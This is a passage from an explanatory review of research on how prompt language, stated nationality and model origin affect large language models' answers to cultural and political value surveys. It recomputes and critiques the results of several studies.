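Venkata also compared the advice with World Values Survey data. He matched each dilemma to a survey question, converted each country's average answer to the 1-to-5 scale used for the advice, and subtracted it from the advice score. On average, the models' advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers. Japan was the only exception, with advice 0.43 points more collectivist than its survey answers. Venkata attributes this to old stereotypes of a hierarchical, group-oriented Japan in the training text.

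The survey questions don't match his descriptions, however. He uses question 45 as a measure of attitudes to divorce, but in the list of variables from the World Values Survey (2023) it asks about greater respect for authority, and divorce is question 185. Three more of his five questions have the wrong description:

| Question number | Venkata's description | Actual subject |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Religion | Importance of religion |
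| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives |
| 45 | Divorce | Greater respect for authority |
| 71 | Deference to authority | Confidence in the government |
| 75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

The error affects Venkata's numbers as well as the labels, because the published answers to question 45 reproduce them. Answers run from 1 (a good thing) to 3 (a bad thing). In the World Values Survey (2024) data, the average is 1.10 for Nigeria, 1.56 for the United States and 2.79 for Japan. Rescaling these averages so that Nigeria is 1 and Japan is 5 puts the United States at 2.10, the figure Venkata gives for American attitudes to divorce.

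His score of 5.00 for Japanese acceptance of divorce therefore comes from a different opinion. In the World Values Survey sample for Japan, 80.6% of respondents said greater respect for authority would be a bad thing.

Venkata says he converted the answers using the ends of each question's scale, but he seems to have used the lowest and highest country averages in his sample. In the World Values Survey data, Mexico's average for confidence in the government is 3.32 out of 4, where 4 means no confidence at all. His stated method would turn this into 4.10, but he lists 5.00. Stretching the scores exaggerates the differences between countries, so a benchmark score of 5 doesn't mean the same as a 5 from the judges.

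These errors undermine the comparison for eight of the ten dilemmas, as well as the overall gap of 0.76 and the apparent exception for Japan. Advice to Japanese users averaged 3.68 over the three cells, close to the averages for China (3.65) and Mexico (3.69). Japan looked exceptional because its benchmark was so high.

The contrasts between the four cells don't use the survey, so they are unaffected. Differences between dilemmas also remain in the advice scores themselves. Adding the benchmarks back to Venkata's reported gaps gives average scores of about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.1 for challenging a manager. The models leaned strongly towards the individual in these family dilemmas and almost not at all in the workplace one.

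## Chinese and American identities tested in both languages

Venkata's dilemmas and the eleven-country survey included prompts in Chinese, but none of those prompts stated an American identity. Two studies released in December 2025 test that combination, as well as a Chinese identity stated in English, and compare models from Chinese and American companies.

### Twenty models and two moral surveys

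Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, tested ten models from each country:

| Origin | Models |
|---|---|
| China | Baichuan2-13B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4-Plus, Kimi 1.5, Kimi K2, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, Yi-34B |
| United States | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick |

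The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2 (MFQ-2), which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each one describes them, from 1 to 5. An example is the statement that children should learn to be loyal to their country. The models also answered 19 WVS questions on whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, on a scale from 1 to 10. The human answers came from 517 Chinese and 515 American respondents for the MFQ-2, and from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents for the WVS.

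Each model took both surveys in English and in Chinese, with a Chinese identity, an American identity or no identity, and answered 20 times in each of the six combinations. The identity was set by a line in the model's standing instructions, such as "You are from China" for the MFQ-2 and "You are a Chinese national" for the WVS. These lines assign the model a persona rather than describe the user, a distinction that *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) examines.

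The researchers compared a model with a person by standardising each one's ratings and calculating the cosine similarity between them. With standardised ratings, this is the same as a correlation, so it is not affected by the overall level of the ratings. The same is true of the correlations in the eleven-country survey.

### Coding each cue by whether it fits the respondent

Haslett and colleagues then ran a regression that estimates how much language, identity and model origin each contribute to similarity. They coded each factor by whether it was congruent with the human respondent, meaning that it belonged to the same country. A congruent factor counts as +0.5 and an incongruent one as −0.5. For example, these are the codes when Llama 4, an American model, answers in English with a Chinese identity:

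| Compared with | Language | Identity | Model origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese respondent | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| An American respondent | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

The two codes differ by one, so a factor's coefficient is the average gain in similarity when that factor matches the respondent compared with when it doesn't. The researchers don't explain how they coded prompts without an identity, which match neither group.

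| Term | MFQ-2 | WVS |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Identity | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Model origin | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Language × identity | 0.003 (p = .30) | 0.006 (p = .01) |
| Language × origin | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| Identity × origin | 0.013 | −0.014 |
| All three | 0.008 (p = .10) | 0.031 |

Prompt language and stated identity each moved answers towards the expected country by about the same small amount. For comparison, the average similarity between a model and a person was 0.207 on the MFQ-2 and 0.430 on the WVS.

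The interaction between language and identity was close to zero. On the WVS, the right language raised similarity by 0.045 when the identity also fitted the respondent and by 0.039 when it didn't. This interaction also compares matched with mismatched cells, because the language and identity codes have the same sign in matched cells and opposite signs in mismatched ones, whichever country the respondent comes from. The 0.006 difference between the two language effects means that answers in matched cells were only 0.003 closer to respondents overall, so mismatched prompts evidently didn't lead the models to give strange answers.

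The model's country of origin affected how much the language and identity cues helped, but the pattern differed between the two surveys. On the MFQ-2, the matching language added 0.025 when the model came from the respondent's country and 0.009 when it didn't. The matching identity added about 0.021 and 0.008, respectively. A Chinese prompt or identity therefore moved Chinese models further toward Chinese respondents than it moved American models. On the WVS, language again helped slightly more when the model came from the respondent's country, but identity helped slightly less, adding 0.031 compared with 0.045.

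The three-way coefficient of 0.031 means that the interaction between language and identity depended on the model's country of origin. When the model came from the respondent's country, the combined effect of the two cues was about 0.022 larger than the sum of their separate effects, and otherwise it was about 0.010 smaller. Haslett and colleagues suggest that the right language helps a model adopt the right identity, but these numbers support that only for identities from the model's own country.

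Most of the p-values in the WVS regression are tiny, but they exaggerate the certainty of the results because the similarity scores are not independent. The regression compares 5,165 people with 17 models in several cells, which gives at least 350,000 scores, but the same people and models recur throughout. A different choice of 17 models could easily change an effect of 0.01.

The WVS regression also has no term for the respondent's nationality, and excluding three models that refused some questions left eight Chinese models and nine American ones. All the models were much closer to American respondents than to Chinese ones, by about 0.30. The one extra American model would therefore produce an origin coefficient of about 0.30 / 17, or 0.018, even if origin made no difference, so the reported 0.008 is not good evidence of an origin effect.

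### The remaining closeness to Americans

In a separate analysis without identities, the researchers compared answers to Chinese prompts with those of Chinese respondents, and answers to English prompts with those of American respondents. Even with the languages matched this way, similarity was 0.30 higher for Americans on the WVS and about 0.175 higher on the MFQ-2.

The coefficients give a rough idea of how much each combination of cues would change the WVS gap:

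| Extra similarity to Americans, estimated | American identity | Chinese identity |
|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Chinese prompt | 0.30 | 0.22 |

In the mismatched cells, language and identity have nearly equal and opposite effects, so the gap stays the same. When the prompt language and stated identity are both Chinese, more than half of the gap between the top-left cell and zero remains. The same calculation for the MFQ-2 gives a range from 0.21 to 0.14.

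The regression behind this table assumes that language changes the gap by the same amount under either identity, apart from differences between Chinese and American models. The study therefore can't show whether a Chinese prompt matters less once the model has a Chinese identity, the pattern Venkata found with users' countries.

The American respondents may also be easier to resemble on the MFQ-2, because even the Chinese respondents' average answers were slightly more similar to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. But this gap was substantially larger for each of the 20 models, so this explains only part of the models' greater similarity to Americans.

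The Care statements contributed most to the gap on the MFQ-2. Americans and the models rated them highly, while Chinese respondents gave them average ratings. Removing them cut the gap by 0.056, about a third. On the WVS, no single question accounted for more than about a tenth of the gap. The questions that contributed most were about homosexuality and casual sex, which the models and Americans rated as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and about corporal punishment and falsely claiming government benefits, which the models and Americans rated as less justifiable.

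### Two languages by three identities

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, James Luther and Donald Brown used Hofstede's VSM instead. They tested four OpenAI models and two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each in the same six combinations of language and identity. The standing instruction was "You are an average person from China answering a survey question", or the same sentence with the United States or no country in place of China. It was written in Chinese for the Chinese prompts.

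Each model completed the 24 questions 20 times per cell, for 17,280 answers in total. The researchers wanted the runs to vary as people in a population do, so they set the temperature to 2, which makes unlikely words more common. The 20 runs in each cell are still repeated answers from one model, not answers from 20 people.

The next table gives the individualism scores. The study's benchmarks are 91 for the United States and 20 for China.

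| Model | English, none | English, US | English, China | Chinese, none | Chinese, US | Chinese, China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.75 | 53.50 | 34.25 | 43.00 | 46.50 | 46.50 |
| GPT-4o | 60.50 | 51.75 | 43.00 | 93.75 | 76.25 | 62.25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.00 | 81.50 | 46.50 | 51.75 | 76.25 | 44.75 |
| GPT-5 | 85.00 | 86.75 | −6.00 | 81.50 | 99.00 | 48.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.50 | 55.25 | 9.75 | 102.50 | 79.75 | 97.25 |
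| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 104.25 | 106.00 | 43.00 | 64.00 | 90.25 | 58.75 |
| Average | 79.2 | 72.5 | 28.4 | 72.8 | 78.0 | 59.6 |

Some scores fall outside the 0–100 range. This also happens in replication studies with people, according to Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix*, which advises taking dimension scores "with a grain of salt".

GPT-4.1 shows how to calculate the effects:

| Contrast for GPT-4.1 | Subtraction | Result |
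|---|---|---|
| Language effect, no identity | 51.75 − 78.00 | −26.25 |
| Language effect, American identity | 76.25 − 81.50 | −5.25 |
| Language effect, Chinese identity | 44.75 − 46.50 | −1.75 |
| Effect of the Chinese identity, in English | 46.50 − 78.00 | −31.50 |
| Effect of the Chinese identity, in Chinese | 44.75 − 51.75 | −7.00 |
| Interaction of Chinese language and Chinese identity | −1.75 − (−26.25) | +24.50 |

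The cues are strongly sub-additive. Together they lowered the score by 33.25, far less than the 57.75 their separate effects add up to.

The language effect under a Chinese identity is 1.75, the smallest change possible on this scale. One point on any of the four individualism questions changes a survey's score by 35, and the average covers 20 completed surveys, so a one-point difference in one answer could account for the whole effect. The language effect without an identity is 15 times as large.

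When GPT-4.1 answered in Chinese as an American, its individualism score rose from 51.75 to 76.25, close to its English scores. The Chinese language therefore seems to have lowered individualism mainly by suggesting a Chinese identity, and stating a different nationality cancelled that effect.

### Where the same model gives the opposite result

GPT-4.1's scores for power distance, the acceptance of unequal power, look completely different:

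| Power distance, GPT-4.1 | No identity | American identity | Chinese identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 11.25 | 17.50 | 100.00 |
| Chinese prompt | 93.00 | 94.25 | 96.50 |

Changing the identity from American to Chinese raised the score by 82.50 in English and by 2.25 in Chinese. Because the two identities scored almost the same in Chinese, a guess about nationality can't explain the language effect here.

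Possible explanations include linguistic association and a difference in how the Chinese version words a question. A translation error that shifts every answer equally is unlikely, because GPT-5 received the same Chinese questions and, when no identity was stated, scored lower in Chinese (10.75) than in English (22.50). But GPT-4.1 may have interpreted one of the questions differently. The formula uses only four questions, including how often subordinates fear contradicting their boss, and the published tables don't give separate results for each.

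GPT-5's individualism scores reverse the pattern in another way. Without an identity, switching the prompt from English to Chinese changed the score by only −3.50. With a Chinese identity, the same switch raised it by 54.25, from −6.00 to 48.25. The score in English was well below the benchmark of 20 for China, which looks like an exaggerated portrait of a collectivist, while the score in Chinese was well above it.

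Averaged over the six models, responses were most collectivist when the prompt gave a Chinese identity in English, with a score of 28.4. The same identity in Chinese averaged 59.6. Five of the six models showed this difference, though DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5 accounted for most of it. On all six dimensions together, prompts with a Chinese identity also came closer to China in English than in Chinese, except with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. *LLMs and Cultural Values* likewise found that adding the native language to a stated culture brought no further benefit.

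The researchers measured closeness by adding up a model's distances from a country's benchmark on the six dimensions. Of the 36 cells, 26 were closer to the United States and 10 to China. Both DeepSeek models were closer to the United States in every cell, even when they answered in Chinese with a Chinese identity.

These distances depend on a constant that the researchers chose for each dimension so that the models' highest and lowest scores lie equally far from 50. If every model had given much more individualist answers, the constant would have cancelled out the shift. A different set of models could therefore have changed which country a model was closer to. The language and identity effects don't depend on the constants.

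In both studies, many models remained closer to Americans even when given a Chinese prompt and a Chinese identity. The two cues had nearly equal effects in Haslett's regression, but Luther and Brown's individualism scores followed the identity much more closely than the language. The wording may partly explain this difference, because telling a model to be "an average person from China" calls for a typical Chinese response more directly than "You are a Chinese national" does. The studies also measured different outcomes. Four of the six models appear in both studies, so giving those four both surveys with both identity lines would be an easy way to test these explanations.

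### Who answers in a mismatched cell

A mismatched cell may not isolate the effect of language, because changing the language while keeping the stated identity fixed can also change what kind of person that identity implies. An American who fills in a questionnaire in Chinese is unusual, and might be the child of immigrants, a translator or someone who has lived in Beijing for years. A Chinese person who answers in English may be a student abroad, an emigrant or a well-educated bilingual.

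*Compared to What?* (2026) explains that, in general, the effect of a prompt edit isn't uniquely defined if the edit can be made in several ways that lead to different answers. "An American answering in Chinese" could mean any of the people above, and the model may assume one of them without stating which. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found a similar problem in simulated shopping experiments, where varying one factor also changed assumptions about things the prompt didn't specify.

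Changing a few words in a persona can have wide effects. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) started from an expert-validated English persona for a simulated patient and replaced only its nationality and language. The symptom descriptions changed in structure and emphasis, and the signs of how severe the illness was became less clear.

Still, five of the six models scored as more collectivist on individualism questions in English than in Chinese. If they had been answering as a Chinese person who had adapted to life in America, their English answers should have been more individualist. The Chinese students whom Ji, Zhang and Nisbett tested shifted in the opposite direction from these models, sorting words less by relationship in English.

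A likelier explanation is that an English prompt about a Chinese person draws on what English texts say about China, including stereotypes. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, provide some support for this in a study of personal advice in 13 languages. They asked eight models either to answer as a native speaker or to write in the language and translate the answer back into English. Compared with the translated answers, the native-speaker persona's answers often used more words about affiliation and positive feelings, but their advice was less concrete. The persona also favoured confrontation more when the models had to choose an action.

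In both December studies, switching the survey to Chinese also translated the line that gave the model its identity. A language effect under a stated identity may therefore come from the language of the questions or from an identity line that works better in one language. An experimenter could separate the two effects by putting an English identity line before Chinese questions and a Chinese one before English questions.

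More detail about the person could make a mismatched cell less ambiguous. The prompt might specify an American who lives in Ohio, speaks only English and is answering through an interpreter. But Gui and Toubia warn that details added as controls can become artificially important to the model. They recommend revealing the experimental design instead. The prompt could explain that the survey exists in both languages and that a coin toss decided which to use, so the language would not be evidence about the respondent.

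Mismatched cells are useful even without such a fix, as long as the result isn't described as the effect of language alone. An earlier experiment, *Evaluating Cultural Adaptability of a Large Language Model* (2024), prompted simulated participants of many nationalities in each of twelve languages, so most of its cells were mismatched. This lets researchers check whether a language shifts answers in the same direction for very different nationalities. An effect that appears only for Americans answering in Chinese would suggest an assumption about that kind of person.

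### Model origin as a third factor

In Haslett's analysis without identities, a model's country of origin made no detectable difference on the MFQ-2 (p > .7). On the WVS, the extra similarity to Americans was about 0.285 for Chinese models and 0.315 for American ones, a small but significant difference. Chinese models might be expected to resemble Chinese respondents more, because China's government requires domestic models to embed socialist values.

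Haslett and colleagues suggest several reasons why models from the two countries are so alike. About half of the text on the web is in English, and Chinese companies may train models on the output of American ones, as OpenAI has alleged of DeepSeek. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless, a goal that resembles the MFQ-2's idea of care. The study didn't test any of these explanations.

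Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, reach the opposite conclusion, that models reflect the values of the countries where they were developed. They asked two American and two Chinese models, in English and Chinese, whether they agreed with 281 statements from the debate website Kialo. For example, the American models tended to agree that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

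But their main comparison used only the statements on which the two groups disagreed, which makes the groups look more different than they are. It also used English for the American models and Chinese for the Chinese ones, so origin and language changed together. Comparing the models in English on all the relevant statements avoids both problems. These are the average scores, on a scale from −2 to +2:

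| Dimension, English prompts | GPT-4.1 | Llama 3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Achievement and success | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.65 | 0.00 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.74 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 0.18 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.61 |

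Llama's scores were closest to DeepSeek's on all six dimensions, and GPT-4.1's were closest to a Chinese model's on five. Prompt language had significant effects in only four of the 24 combinations of model and dimension. Negru and colleagues note that Qwen matched Chinese values well while DeepSeek often didn't, and suggest that DeepSeek may have been aimed at a more international audience. With two models per country, differences between companies could easily be mistaken for differences between countries.

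## Every country in every language: value surveys and a political test

Haslett and colleagues crossed Chinese and American identities with Chinese and English, so half of the cells that stated an identity were mismatched. With twenty countries and their twenty languages, 380 of 400 cells are mismatched, so one odd combination, such as an American answering in Chinese, has little influence on the overall result.

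In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran Hofstede's Values Survey Module (VSM) for all 400 combinations of country and language. They tested five American models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 70B) and five Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V2.5, GLM-4 9B and three sizes of Qwen2.5). In a standing instruction translated into the language of the questions, they gave the model the role of an average person from the country. They ran each prompt three times at temperature 0.

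Every prompt named a country, so the grid shows how answers vary by country but not how they would change if the prompt named none.

### Four summaries of 400 cells

The researchers summarised the grid in four ways:

| Summary | Cells |
|---|---|
| Matched language | One per country, such as Turkey in Turkish |
| English | All 20 countries in English |
| Chinese | All 20 countries in Chinese |
| Language average | All 400, averaged over the languages for each country |

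Comparing the first summary with the last shows whether matching the language to the country helps. Each country and each language appears exactly once among the matched cells, so a country that scores well in every language raises the matched average and the overall average equally. The same is true of a language that works well for every country. Any difference between the two averages must therefore be an interaction, meaning that it comes from particular combinations of country and language.

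Sukiennik and colleagues report that matching the prompt language to the country usually, but not always, improved alignment, and that English produced the best average alignment across all countries. These findings are compatible because the first is an interaction between language and country, while the second is an overall effect of language. They show these comparisons only in charts and did not publish the 400 scores, so readers can't calculate either effect precisely.

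American models came closer to the American scores in English and to the Chinese scores in Chinese. Chinese models showed the opposite pattern. In both languages, they also came closer to the American scores than the American models did.

The models' scores for all twenty countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every dimension, so a country with average published scores, such as India, looks well represented by accident. To correct for this, the researchers divided each country's distance from the global average by the models' error for that country. A model that gave the global average for every country would get a ratio of 1.

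The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany, 1.03 for Japan, and 1.02 for India and Spain. It was below 1 for the other fifteen countries, where the global average would have been a better guess than the models' answers. Bangladesh had the lowest ratio, at 0.59.

The ratios depend on how the researchers placed the models' scores on a 0–100 scale, because the VSM formulas contain arbitrary constants. A high ratio also doesn't prove that a model adapts to a country. A model that ignored its role and always answered like an American would get a high ratio for the United States.

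### A political test in 33 languages

*Navigating the Political Compass* (Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin, 2025) gave 15 models a test of 62 statements, such as "The freer the market, the freer the people." For each statement, the models had to choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree. The test converts the answers into an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

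The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B, three sizes of Gemma 2, three Llama models from versions 3.1 to 3.3, and five sizes of Qwen2.5. Each one answered every statement up to five times, and the most common answer counted. To assign a nationality, the researchers added a phrase such as "As an Italian citizen", which is a persona instruction. They ran three sets of combinations:

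| Scenario | Nationality | Prompt language | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | 50 nationalities | English | 50 |
| Language | None | 33 languages | 33 |
| Nationality and language | 50 nationalities | Official languages of the country | 67 |

Fourteen of the 67 combinations in the last row use English and repeat the first scenario, which leaves 136 different combinations in total. A full grid, with an extra row for no nationality, would have 1,683, so most pairings, such as German nationality with Hindi, are not tested.

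For each scenario, the researchers found the centre of a model's positions and measured how far the positions lay from it. Averaged over the models, this distance was 1.24 points for nationalities, 3.15 for languages and 3.00 for both together. They concluded that language affects the models more than nationality does.

Their significance tests support the same conclusion. With the nationality fixed, switching from English to an official language changed a score significantly in 19 of 30 tests (two per model). Adding a nationality without changing the language changed a score significantly in 11. Another analysis found significant differences in 56% of answer sets when the language changed and 23% when a nationality was added. But the two published lists of significant pairs seem to contain the same pairs, so one list is probably a mistake.

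The distances also understate the effect of nationality, because they measure only how much nationalities differ from one another, not any shift they all share. GPT-4o's social score in English was −5.44 with no nationality stated and averaged −2.76 when one was stated. This 2.68-point shift is more than twice the average distance of 1.25 between the model's results for each nationality and their centre. Across the 14 models that completed the test in English without a nationality, adding a nationality moved the centre by about 2 points on average.

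Measuring both factors from the same starting point, GPT-4o's position in English with no stated nationality, gives a fairer comparison. In the published scores, changing the language moved GPT-4o 3.8 points on average, and stating a nationality moved it 2.8 points. The median was 2.6 points for both, so a typical nationality moved it about as far as a typical language. A few extreme languages, mainly Chinese, Urdu, Turkmen and Korean, account for the higher language average.

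### Rows, columns and what remains

In a full grid with countries as rows and languages as columns, the differences between row averages show the effect of stated culture, averaged over languages, and the differences between column averages show the effect of language, averaged over countries. The variation that remains after accounting for both effects is interaction plus noise.

The political test contains some small full grids. GPT-4o completed it in both English and Arabic for six Arab nationalities, with these social scores:

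| Nationality | English | Arabic | Row average | Arabic minus English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algerian | −1.49 | −2.92 | −2.21 | −1.43 |
| Egyptian | −1.38 | −3.38 | −2.38 | −2.00 |
| Iraqi | −1.38 | −3.03 | −2.21 | −1.65 |
| Moroccan | −1.90 | −3.03 | −2.47 | −1.13 |
| Saudi Arabian | 0.62 | −0.41 | 0.11 | −1.03 |
| Yemeni | −1.54 | −3.03 | −2.29 | −1.49 |
| Column average | −1.18 | −2.63 | −1.91 | −1.45 |

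The average of all twelve cells is −1.91. The Egyptian row averages 0.47 below that and the English column 0.73 above it, so the predicted score for the Egyptian persona in English is −1.91 − 0.47 + 0.73 = −1.65. The actual score is −1.38, which is 0.27 higher than predicted.

Measured by the sum of squared deviations over the grid, nationality explains 59.5% of the variation in this extract and language explains 38.6%. The row and column averages together leave only 1.9% unexplained.

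These percentages depend heavily on which countries the grid includes. Five of the nationalities have almost the same row average, and Saudi Arabia's is more than 2 points higher. Without Saudi Arabia, language accounts for 95% of the variation. Any finding that language matters more than nationality, or the reverse, is therefore specific to the countries and languages tested.

The extract also omits the row with no nationality, where GPT-4o scored −5.44 in English and −6.31 in Arabic. Adding an Arab nationality raised the score by an average of 4.3 points in English and 3.7 in Arabic. Prompting in Arabic lowered the score, with or without a nationality. If Arabic worked mainly as a hint that the respondent was Arab, it should have raised the score too.

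With only one score per cell, the interaction can't be separated from noise. Each cell needs repeated measurements, preferably with different wordings. Sukiennik and colleagues averaged their three runs, which would barely have differed at temperature 0 anyway.

### The same answer to every statement

A large grid needs more translations than anyone can easily check. Helwe and colleagues used Google Translate. Before each test, they checked whether the model could translate an English text into the test language and back without changing its meaning much. A model can pass this check and still misunderstand a political statement or a list of answer options.

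Every model that completed the test in Thai answered "strongly disagree" to all 62 statements, as the researchers acknowledge. This gives an economic score of 0.00 and a social score of −4.36. The economic statements balance out, but more of the social ones must favour authority, so rejecting every statement gives a libertarian score. The same scores appear in twelve other tests without a nationality, in languages including Malay, Persian, Russian and Korean, so those models probably rejected everything too.

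The mirror image, 0.00 and 4.36, also recurs and probably comes from strong agreement with everything. When the prompt was in German and gave no nationality, all 14 models that completed the test had social scores between 2.41 and 4.67 and economic scores near zero. It seems unlikely that German makes 14 models from five companies authoritarian. The translated prompt may be faulty, since GPT-4o failed to complete the test in German, which it surely understands.

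This problem can also look like an interaction. GPT-4o's social scores for China were:

| Prompt language | No nationality | Chinese nationality |
|---|---|---|
| English | −5.44 | −1.85 |
| Chinese | 4.67 | 4.51 |

The nationality raised the score by 3.59 in English and lowered it by 0.16 in Chinese. The language and nationality cues may overlap. But both Chinese scores are close to what strong agreement with every statement would produce, so the model may have agreed with everything in Chinese regardless of nationality. The individual answers would show which explanation is right.

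Another problem is that averages for different models cover different languages. A model failed a test if it didn't give a valid answer to every statement, so GPT-4o completed the test in 25 of the 33 languages and Mistral 7B in only 14. No model completed it in Afrikaans or Tsonga.

### Few items and hidden cells

Adding countries and languages to an experiment doesn't add questions to the test. *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), which also uses 62 statements per language, reports 95% confidence intervals for its average political scores of −2.07 to −0.04 in English and −0.97 to 0.86 in Spanish. The averages are about a point apart, but the intervals overlap considerably. The VSM has only four questions per dimension, so one bad translation can shift the scores in a whole column of the grid.

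Averages over a large grid also hide notable individual results. GPT-4o's positions in different languages were on average 3.41 points from their centre, but Arabic moved it only 1.4 points from its English position, while Chinese moved it 11.5. Its average social score across nationalities was −2.76, but a North Korean persona scored 3.33. If a researcher publishes only averages, readers can't find such results or check whether a faulty prompt caused them.

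### Newer grids

The two large studies tested only models from before 2026. Newer studies test more recent models but include fewer countries in their full grids.

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey of everyday norms. People from 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, such as arguing at a party, from extremely inappropriate to extremely appropriate. The models had to forecast the average rating in a named society.

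In English, the models' estimates varied between societies only 43% to 49% as much as the survey ratings did. The models therefore still make countries too similar, as Sukiennik and colleagues found with older models. Using the local language, which the researchers also tested for 16 societies, removed 22% to 69% of the shortfall in variation, depending on the model.

Greater variation isn't necessarily more accurate, so the researchers checked it by pairing each of Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey with each of the four countries' languages. In two models, the extra variation followed the real differences better than the English estimates had, but not in the other two. Another test compared Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where the survey used the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries' ratings, in English or in Arabic.

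In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) varied the language of the questions separately from the language of the identity line. The two-country studies had always changed both together. In September 2026, they gave the VSM to JEV, a TypeSafe model that returns a probability for each answer option and never writes text. JEV answered as 12 Saudi and 12 American personas with matching ages and genders. The researchers compared JEV's profiles only with each other and used the gap between Hofstede's Saudi and American scores as a reference.

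In English, the difference between Saudi and American personas covered 87% of that gap along its direction, compared with 62% in Arabic. When the researchers mixed the languages, the smaller difference mostly appeared with Arabic questions rather than Arabic descriptions. This suggests that, at least for JEV, translating the identity line is not the main reason a persona has less effect in another language. The model was also less confident in Arabic, which could explain part of the result because spreading probability over more options pulls average answers together.

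Studies of political personas give mixed evidence on whether changing the prompt language shifts every persona's answers equally. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested ideological personas in 14 languages. Changing the language often moved political scores by about 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left the personas in the same order. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested five Argentine political identities in English, Spanish and French. Qwen-2.5 showed no clear language shift without an identity, but it did show one between Spanish and English for two of the five identities. A single language effect therefore can't describe all the results for that model, and testing it only without an identity would have missed these shifts.

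## Stating a culture as the user's, the model's or a third person's

Experimenters have stated a culture in three ways: as the user's country, as a role for the model or as the subject of a forecast. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, James Wedgwood and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University tested whether these wordings are interchangeable. They gave 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B with four prompts:

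| Prompt | Added sentence, in its English version | Who comes from Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Language only | None | Nobody stated |
| User statement | "I am from Egypt." | The user |
| Persona instruction | "Answer as if you are from Egypt." | The person the model plays |
| Forecast instruction | "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" | A third person |

The answer to a factual question shouldn't depend on whether the prompt describes the user, the model's role or a third person. A 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive in all three cases. The wording may matter for questions about values. Asking the model how an Egyptian would answer calls for a forecast, which can be checked against Egyptians' own survey answers. Telling the model to answer as an Egyptian also calls for an Egyptian's answer, but in the first person. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) separates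 answering as a persona from answering about one, on the hypothesis that the two produce different portrayals.

A model that changes its answer after a persona or forecast instruction is following that instruction. The statement "I am from Egypt" contains no instruction, and the question is still addressed to the model. Only the user statement therefore tests how a model treats a user. If the answer changes, the model has adapted it without being told to, but a model that gives the same answer hasn't made a mistake.

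All four prompts ended by telling the model to choose a listed option and, if unsure, the one that "best matches your view". This contradicts the instruction to forecast somebody else's view, and may have shifted some forecasts towards the model's own answers. The user statement is ambiguous too, because a model might read "I am from Egypt" before a survey question as describing the person filling in the survey, and treat it as a persona.

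### Shift and directional alignment

The researchers measured how far an answer moved and whether it moved towards the people surveyed. Call the model's answer to the plain English question B, its answer to the tested prompt R, and the distribution of human answers H. With d as a distance between 0 and 1, the two measures are:

Shift = d(R, B)

Directional alignment = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

If the answer options have a natural order, d(R, H) is the average distance along the scale between the model's answer and each respondent's. Otherwise, it is the share of respondents who chose a different option from the model's.

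Take a question on whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing, something the respondent doesn't mind, or a bad thing, with the three answers at 0, 0.5 and 1. Suppose that 20% of respondents in some country say good, 50% don't mind and 30% say bad. If the model says "bad" in English, its distance from respondents is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45. The possible answers to a prompt that names the country would score as follows:

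| Answer after naming the country | Shift | Distance from respondents | Directional alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Don't mind | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| Good | 1 | 0.55 | −0.10 |

The largest shift gives the worst result because the model's answer goes past those of most respondents. Even the best answer leaves a distance of 0.25, since one answer can't match a divided population.

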